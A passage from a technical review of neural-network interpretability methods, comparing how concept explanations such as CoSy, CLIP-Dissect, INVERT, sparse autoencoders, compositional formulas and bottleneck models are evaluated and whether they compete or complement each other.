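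They then check whether the concepts that contribute most to an answer are in the picture and whether the map highlights the right place. If "horn" is the main reason for the answer "rhinoceros", a horn should be visible and the map should be brightest there.

On a dataset of bird photographs, even the most important concepts were often absent from the picture. When they were present, the maps often covered the whole bird or highlighted the wrong part. Aysel and colleagues attribute this partly to concepts that naturally occur together.

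The location test is somewhat harsh, because these models learn their concepts from activations averaged over the whole image, so training doesn't reward them for locating a concept correctly. Failing the presence test is harder to excuse, because a user who reads that the model relied on a concept will assume that the concept is in the image.

### Making pictures to fit the description

Labelled data limit the descriptions one can test, since few datasets mark "grass near animals". *CoSy* avoids this by generating the pictures:

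1. Give the description to a text-to-image model and generate a set of pictures, for example 50.
2. Run them through the network, along with ordinary photographs as controls, and average each activation map.
3. Compare the two sets of values. One score is the AUC for telling generated pictures from controls. The other is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation of the controls.

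Kopf and colleagues, who developed CoSy, first tested it on final-layer neurons with known classes. The correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in four networks, while random names had 0.44 to 0.49, so the scores can be used to distinguish a correct description from an arbitrary one.

They then compared three methods on 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. These are the average AUCs:

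| Network and training data | MILAN (sentences) | CLIP-Dissect (words) | INVERT (formulas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN did little better than chance, partly because it often produces descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model can't easily draw. But such descriptions are also too vague for people, so the low score is partly fair.

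The comparison between INVERT and CLIP-Dissect is less clear. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, so an AUC test favours it, and CLIP-Dissect does better on the second score for all four convolutional networks. Kopf and colleagues also limited INVERT to one concept per label, so the comparison doesn't test whether longer formulas are better. They didn't include compositional explanations based on masks.

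Both of CoSy's scores fail the missing-labels check, and Oikarinen and colleagues explain why this is hard to avoid. If the description is "cat", only the generated pictures count as cats, although some of the control photographs may show cats too. The test therefore needs a score that changes little when labels are missing. But such a score also changes little when a description is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated pictures only to measure precision, and existing pictures to measure recall.

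Researchers still use CoSy, and *LINE* (2026) describes it as a benchmark. But LINE also generates pictures while it looks for a label, so a high CoSy score for LINE could partly reflect that the labeling and the scoring use the same kind of picture.

### Asking a language model to predict the neuron

In 2023, Bills and colleagues introduced an automatic test for explanations of neurons in language models. They had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL from texts that strongly activated them. A second model, the simulator, then used each description to predict the neuron's activation at every token of a new text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

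Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. They also point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the description. Many researchers adopted the test anyway, including for the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some later versions only require predicting whether a text activates the feature, which is easier than predicting how strongly.

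The choice of texts can also inflate a description's score. To save money, researchers often take half of the sample from texts that strongly activate the neuron and half at random. Suppose a neuron fires on 0.2 per cent of texts, all about dogs, and its description is "animals", which fits 10 per cent of texts. In the full collection, only 2 per cent of the texts about animals activate the neuron, so the description's precision is 2 per cent. But a sample of 25 strongly activating texts and 25 random ones would contain about 27 or 28 texts about animals, and 25 of them would activate the neuron, so the precision would appear to be about 90 per cent.

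Correlation fails the extra-labels check with this kind of sample, although it passes with ordinary random samples. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for descriptions that had done very well in simulation.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

None of these tests measures whether a neuron or feature affects the output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with other methods on two practical tasks. The first is detecting whether a text contains a concept. The second, steering, does measure an effect on the output, because the method has to make a model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

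The experiments used two layers from each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each task had 500 concepts, sampled from the published descriptions of SAE features for these models. For each concept, the supervised methods got 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the data for one concept cost less than a cent.

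The simplest supervised method, DiffMean, subtracts a layer's average activity on texts without the concept from its average activity on texts with it. In a layer with two dimensions, averages of (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it would give a difference of (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. One can detect the concept by measuring how far a text's activity extends in this direction, and steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activity.

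The detection test included some deliberately difficult texts that use a related word in another sense, such as a text about money when the concept is river banks. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. This penalises a method that inserts the concept but produces nonsense.

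For steering, telling the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. Among methods that change the model's activity, only ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues that learns one direction for both steering and detection, came close to these two. For detection, methods such as DiffMean did best. SAEs did worse than DiffMean and ReFT-r1 on both tasks.

These results count against using an SAE to control a known concept, especially since the SAE should have had some advantage: the concepts came from its own list of descriptions. But DiffMean can only find a concept that someone has already thought of, and the benchmark doesn't test whether an SAE can reveal an unexpected one. Prompting, which steered best, doesn't explain anything about the network.

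It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to the SAE itself. AxBench picks a feature by its description, so if the description is wrong, a good feature gets a bad score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this possibility with features for Gemma-2-9B and posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with words such as "baseball":

1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, the feature predicts the tag.
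2. Score each pair of feature and tag with a version of F1 adjusted for how common the tag is.
3. Drop tags with too few posts, and features that do badly on Arad and colleagues' output score.
4. Keep the best 50 pairs and choose the steering strength for each pair separately. AxBench had used one strength for all features.

With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning, but remained behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal. They also consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since the model was trained to follow instructions. Even when they selected features without the output score, the features often had the effect their labels suggested, so a good match on the input side can sometimes predict influence.

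The reply shows that AxBench underestimated what some SAE features can do. It doesn't reverse the result for a user who needs a particular concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, while AxBench fixed its concepts beforehand. Their method also needs labelled texts, and not needing labels was one of the main attractions of SAEs.

### One formalism for built-in and post-hoc methods

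The framework that Kůr and colleagues published in September 2026 compares methods by how much of a network's answer their concepts preserve. It divides the network into a part h, which turns the input into a layer's activity, and a part g, which turns that activity into the answer. A concept method adds an encoder E, which turns the activity into concept values, and a decoder D, which turns those values back into activity:

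input → h → activity → E → concept values → D → rebuilt activity → g → answer

There are three errors to measure, each as a root mean square over many inputs:

- The *reconstruction error* is the difference between the original and the rebuilt activity.
- The *fidelity error* is the difference between the network's original answer and its answer from the rebuilt activity.
- The *completeness error* is the smallest possible error when any function at all may compute the answer from the concept values.

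Kůr and colleagues prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where L limits how much g can amplify a change in the activity. The first inequality holds because D followed by g is one of the functions that the completeness error allows. The second is the guarantee mentioned earlier in connection with ICE.

The limit can be far larger than the actual error. Suppose the activity is two numbers, a and b, and the answer is 2a, so L is 2. If the decoder reconstructs a exactly but is wrong about b by 0.5, the limit is 1, but the answer doesn't change. In tests on a ResNet-50, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier, mainly because most reconstruction errors were in directions that hardly affect the answer.

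ACE's clusters, ICE's factorisation and SAEs all have an encoder and a decoder, so the errors can be used to compare how well each method preserves the same network's answer with, say, 25 concepts. The framework also covers how much each concept contributes to an answer. If D and g only add up weighted inputs, three common ways of calculating contributions agree, and the contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the answer from the rebuilt activity. With a nonlinear decoder the three can disagree, and in the ResNet-50 tests the guaranteed limit was hundreds of times larger than the actual error.

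The comparison is much less informative for built-in concepts. A bottleneck model computes its answer from its concept values, so there is nothing to rebuild and all three errors are zero by definition. They are zero even for the leaky model from the previous section, which used its value for "car" to tell streets from car parks. Kůr and colleagues put post-hoc bottleneck models in the same group. For these models, all three errors are also zero, even if the models often disagree with the network they were built from, because the framework compares each model with itself.

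TCAV and Network Dissection have no decoder, so the guarantees don't apply to them directly. Treating a layer's neurons as the concepts would make the reconstruction perfect, but it would still be perfect if someone shuffled all the neurons' labels.

The same is true of Schmalwasser and colleagues' random directions. With enough of them, all three errors would be zero even if someone had named the directions "crossing" and "piano". Kůr and colleagues say that a concept's meaning has to be evaluated separately.

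## Why were the families treated as complementary, and does the reason hold?

Although formulas, words and sentences can all take the same test, La Rosa and Gilpin compared their open-vocabulary explanations only with other versions of compositional explanations. They left out sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and all other open-vocabulary methods. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The other families differ from compositional explanations in goal, scope, assumptions, representation and phase.
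2. The other families can't measure the spatial alignment between a neuron's activations and a concept.
3. Researchers have therefore traditionally regarded them as complementary to compositional explanations, not as competitors.
4. As a result, nobody compares them, and no established protocol for doing so exists.
5. A fair comparison would take substantial adaptations, which are beyond the scope of the paper.

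La Rosa and Gilpin use the first four steps almost word for word in their paper on optimal explanations, but they replace the fifth with a better reason. That paper is about whether a search finds the best formula, and a comparison with CLIP-Dissect wouldn't help answer that. The same reason doesn't apply to the open-vocabulary paper, because it offers a way to describe neurons without human masks, which CLIP-Dissect had already done.

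Step 4 is also a weak reason for leaving methods out. If there is no protocol because nobody has made the comparison, someone has to make the first comparison without one.

### Three accounts of neuron 56

To show how the families differ, La Rosa and Gilpin take neuron 56 of the scene classifier, whose best compositional explanation is the formula "(table OR chair) AND dining room". CLIP-Dissect labels the same neuron "inn" and ranks "hunting lodge" and "hotel breakfast area" among the next-best labels. Their other example is an SAE, which describes the whole layer rather than neuron 56. They conclude that only the compositional explanation combines locating concepts, joining them by logic and describing a single neuron.

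None of the other families described so far has all three properties, so this seems right. But it shows only that compositional explanations are different, and different methods can still compete.

Two explanations are complementary if they answer different questions, because both can be right and a user gains from having both. If they answer the same question differently, they compete, and the user has a reason to prefer one. Two methods can therefore be complements for one user and competitors for another, depending on what each user wants to know.

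Only the formula identifies which part of a picture makes neuron 56 fire, but both the formula and "inn" are possible answers to what the neuron detects, and they make different predictions. According to the formula, the neuron should fire at the table in a family's dining room but not at the lobby of an inn that has no dining room. "Inn" suggests the reverse. A few dozen pictures of each kind would show which label predicts the neuron better.

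The second question is fairly common. La Rosa and Gilpin, for example, introduce their work as part of the effort to find out what individual neurons learn.

Bottleneck models are a much clearer case of complements, because a new model with built-in concepts can't explain neuron 56 of an existing network.

### Is there such a tradition?

La Rosa and Gilpin cite no earlier work for the traditional view. The closest statement is in the 2023 paper on clustered explanations, where La Rosa and colleagues call their work "orthogonal" to methods based on captions or image-text models because those methods could also use activation ranges. CLIP-Dissect, for example, could choose a separate word for each range of a neuron's values. This proposal to combine methods doesn't depend on spatial alignment.

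Other researchers had been comparing methods across families for years. In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi compared single neurons with combinations of neurons, using the same masks and score for both. In *WWW* (2024), Ahn, Kim and Kim compared their own method with Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect in one table. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) reports that its descriptions did better than those of existing methods in large crowdsourced studies.

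These comparisons mostly leave out formulas, though. Ahn and colleagues discuss Mu and Andreas's formulas but don't test them. They also left Network Dissection out of their side-by-side examples because it works only with Broden's images and labels, a practical obstacle that the open-vocabulary method removes.

So researchers have tended not to compare other families with compositional explanations, but there is little sign that they had agreed on a reason.

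### Can the other families measure where a concept is?

Some concept-based methods, including CLIP-Dissect and most concept bottleneck models, can't show where in an image a concept appears, because they discard location. But a direction in a convolutional layer does produce a map of where its concept appears, because every neuron in the layer has a value at every position.

Take the earlier toy layer, in which "piano" is the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a picture with four positions:

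| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is there | Piano | Piano | Crossing | Dog |
| Neuron 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With a cut-off of 0.9, the last row's mask covers positions 1 and 2, so its IoU with "piano" is 2/2 = 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, neuron 1 fires at positions 1, 2 and 3, so its IoU is 2/3 with "piano" and 3/3 = 1 with "piano OR crossing".

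The same score therefore works for a neuron and for a direction. The two perfect results don't conflict, because one is about where the layer represents pianos and the other about what makes neuron 1 fire. La Rosa and Gilpin are right that these are different questions, but they differ in scope, not in whether alignment can be measured.

Researchers already measure alignment for directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) shows maps for its directions, each with a concept name and an IoU, and explains how these directions correspond to the encoder and decoder of an SAE.

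*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that the usual measures for SAEs don't directly test whether features match meaningful concepts. But *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did test this on ADE20K, the same collection that La Rosa and Gilpin used. SAE features matched the labelled concepts better than three simpler ways of decomposing a layer on almost all measures.

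*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) tests location more directly, with two measures:

- For each labelled class, it finds the SAE feature that detects the class best and divides that feature's F1 by the F1 of a trained linear classifier. A feature with 0.6 where the classifier reaches 0.8 gets 0.75.
- It checks whether two positions in the same labelled region have more similar features than two positions in different regions. The pairs are equally far apart, which matters because neighbouring positions tend to look alike anyway.

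The paper's own design, SPATIAL-SAE, improved all the interpretability measures, though reconstruction apparently got somewhat worse. The paper's use of F1 instead of IoU makes little difference. When both scores cover the same positions, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so they rank features in the same order.

Step 2 is therefore too general. La Rosa and Gilpin couldn't have known about the 2026 papers when they first made the argument, but Net2Vec had been available for seven years.

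Their claim that the goal matters is better supported. Fong and Vedaldi learned two vectors for each concept in the same layer, one by locating the concept in pictures and one by judging whether it was present. The closest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" for the first vector and "muzzle" and "paw" for the second, although "muzzle" was also third on the first list. Still, a user would get a different idea of which concepts the network represents as similar to "dog" depending on which vector they used.

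### How much adaptation would a comparison take?

Someone has to train an SAE on the right layer and decide which of its features to compare with which neurons.

For CLIP-Dissect, very little. The people in the user study by La Rosa and Gilpin could have rated "inn" as well.

One could also give the word "inn" to the segmentation model and compute the IoU of the masks it draws. But this comparison could favour the formula, which is chosen for having the highest IoU. If "inn" is on the concept list, the optimal formula can't score lower than "inn" on the same pictures. A fair test would use new pictures, or a measure that neither method is designed to maximise.

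One candidate is label masking, which La Rosa and colleagues proposed in 2023. It hides everything in a picture except the part that the label covers, runs the masked picture through the network, and measures how similar the neuron's activations are to the original ones. For the neuron in the earlier example that fires on water, keeping only the water should barely change its activations, while keeping only the boat should stop it from firing. The test works for any label that someone can turn into a mask.

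Converting in the other direction loses more. To score a formula on whole pictures, one has to check whether each picture contains the concepts. "Red AND car" then fits a picture of a green car next to a red door, although the picture contains no red car. A formula that describes the neuron well might therefore score badly because of the conversion.

### Ten methods on five dimensions

The table uses the five dimensions from La Rosa and Gilpin's first step. Under "needs" it gives the main requirement besides the network's activations.

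| Method | Goal | Scope | Needs | Representation | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional explanations | Alignment | Neuron | Masks | Formula | After training |
| Network Dissection | Alignment | Neuron | Masks | One concept | After training |
| Net2Vec | Alignment | Layer | Masks | Weights on neurons | After training |
| CLIP-Dissect | Association | Neuron | Word list, image-text model | One concept | After training |
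| INVERT | Association | Neuron | Picture labels | Formula | After training |
| Linear explanations | Association | Neuron | Picture labels or image-text model | Weights on concepts | After training |
| MILAN | Association, using the active regions | Neuron | Trained captioning model | Sentence | After training |
| TCAV | Influence | Layer | Example pictures, gradients | Score | After training |
| Sparse autoencoder | Reconstruction | Layer | Nothing further | Directions without names | After training |
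| Concept bottleneck model | Prediction through concepts | Whole model | Concept labels, training | Concept values | Built in |

Bottleneck models differ from compositional explanations on all five dimensions, and TCAV and SAEs differ on four. But INVERT differs only in its goal and what it needs, and Net2Vec differs only in its scope and representation. La Rosa and Gilpin's phrase "differ fundamentally" therefore fits bottleneck models much better than it fits INVERT.

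Some of the differences are linked. In the table, every method that aims at alignment needs masks, and no other method does. The only method with built-in concepts is also the only one that requires training the model. SAEs need no data about concepts, so their directions have no names.

Representation and scope combine more freely with the goal. Some alignment methods use single concepts and others use formulas, and the same is true of association methods. Alignment methods also exist for both neurons and layers.

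No row of the table has a logical formula for a direction in a layer, but that combination also seems possible. The search for a formula uses only masks, and La Rosa and Gilpin note that it doesn't depend on the type of model. Someone could turn an SAE feature's map into a mask and search for the formula that fits it best. The result might be "piano" for one feature and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for another. The two families would then complement each other in practice, because one would describe the units that the other supplies.

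MILAN is hard to classify. La Rosa and Gilpin list it among the methods that correlate descriptions with activations, but its captioning model uses the locations where a neuron fires to choose a description. MILAN does not measure how well the description fits those locations.

### Adding location to open-vocabulary names

Newer methods do something similar with CLIP. *SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) starts from pictures that strongly activate a neuron and masks out the regions where the neuron is inactive. CLIP then matches what remains with a word. For the neuron that fires on water, this hides the boat, so CLIP is less likely to choose "boat". Masking can't separate a zebra crossing from its stripes, because they are in the same place.

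Srinivas and colleagues tested the names with human ratings and an automatic check that used generated pictures. In the stricter version of the check, a generated picture counts as a success if it activates the neuron as strongly as the top 0.1 per cent of inputs. The success rate, averaged over four layers of ResNet-50, was 23.2 per cent for SAND, 15.7 for CLIP-Dissect, 12.4 for Network Dissection and 9.6 for MILAN.

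This is the kind of comparison that supposedly has no protocol, and it includes an alignment-based method. It isn't neutral, though, because its generated pictures favour narrow names, as CoSy's do, and it ignores whether the neuron fires in the right part of the picture.

WWW, the method of Ahn and colleagues, uses location at a later stage. It first names each neuron from the pictures that activate it most, giving every concept the score

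score = average of [cos(picture, "a photo of a piano") − cos(picture, "a photo of")]

where cos is the similarity between CLIP's vectors. It keeps every concept that scores above a set fraction of the best score, such as 95 per cent.

The second term is the same for every concept, so subtracting it can't change their order, but it does change how many are kept. Suppose two concepts have raw similarities of 0.30 and 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.285, both are kept. Subtracting 0.20 from each gives scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and the cut-off becomes 0.095, so only the first is kept. In tests by Ahn and colleagues, this subtraction raised the F1 of the names from 0.34 to 0.42.

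They tested the names on final-layer neurons. These are the shares of neurons for which a method found the exact class name:

| Network | Word list | CLIP-Dissect | WWW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, objects | 1,000 class names | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-50, objects | About 80,000 nouns | 45.6% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 365 class names | 72.3% | 66.0% |
| ResNet-18, scenes | About 80,000 nouns | 10.4% | 14.2% |

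WWW does better with the long word list, but it may have an advantage there because it can return several names for one neuron. Network Dissection found the right name for only 0.1 per cent of the ResNet-50 neurons. That result is weak evidence about alignment methods, because a final-layer neuron has one value per picture and so has no map to compare with a mask. Broden's vocabulary also lacks many of the class names.

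To explain an answer, WWW estimates how much each neuron contributed to it by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the output and dropping the sign. It then makes a heat map by adding up the activation maps of the most important neurons, weighted by their contributions. Without the sign, a neuron that made the answer less likely counts as much as one that made it more likely.

Ahn and colleagues write that Network Dissection and compositional explanations fall short on "where", which La Rosa and Gilpin consider the methods' strength. But Ahn and colleagues use "where" to mean the part of one picture that mattered for one answer, while La Rosa and Gilpin use it to mean the overlap between a neuron and a concept across a whole dataset.

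Ahn and colleagues show that their heat maps can help catch errors, though they don't check the maps against human masks. If the heat map for a picture looks unlike the typical map for the predicted class, the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Checking for this mismatch caught more mistakes than using the network's own confidence did.

*Concept-SAE* (2025) mixes the families further. For each named concept, it predicts a score for the picture and a map of where the concept is, then multiplies the two. A decoder rebuilds the layer's activity from the results, as in an SAE. A training penalty encourages each concept to contribute to only a few neurons or positions. The decoder's weights can therefore indicate which neurons a concept is tied to, a link that La Rosa and Gilpin find missing in ordinary SAEs.
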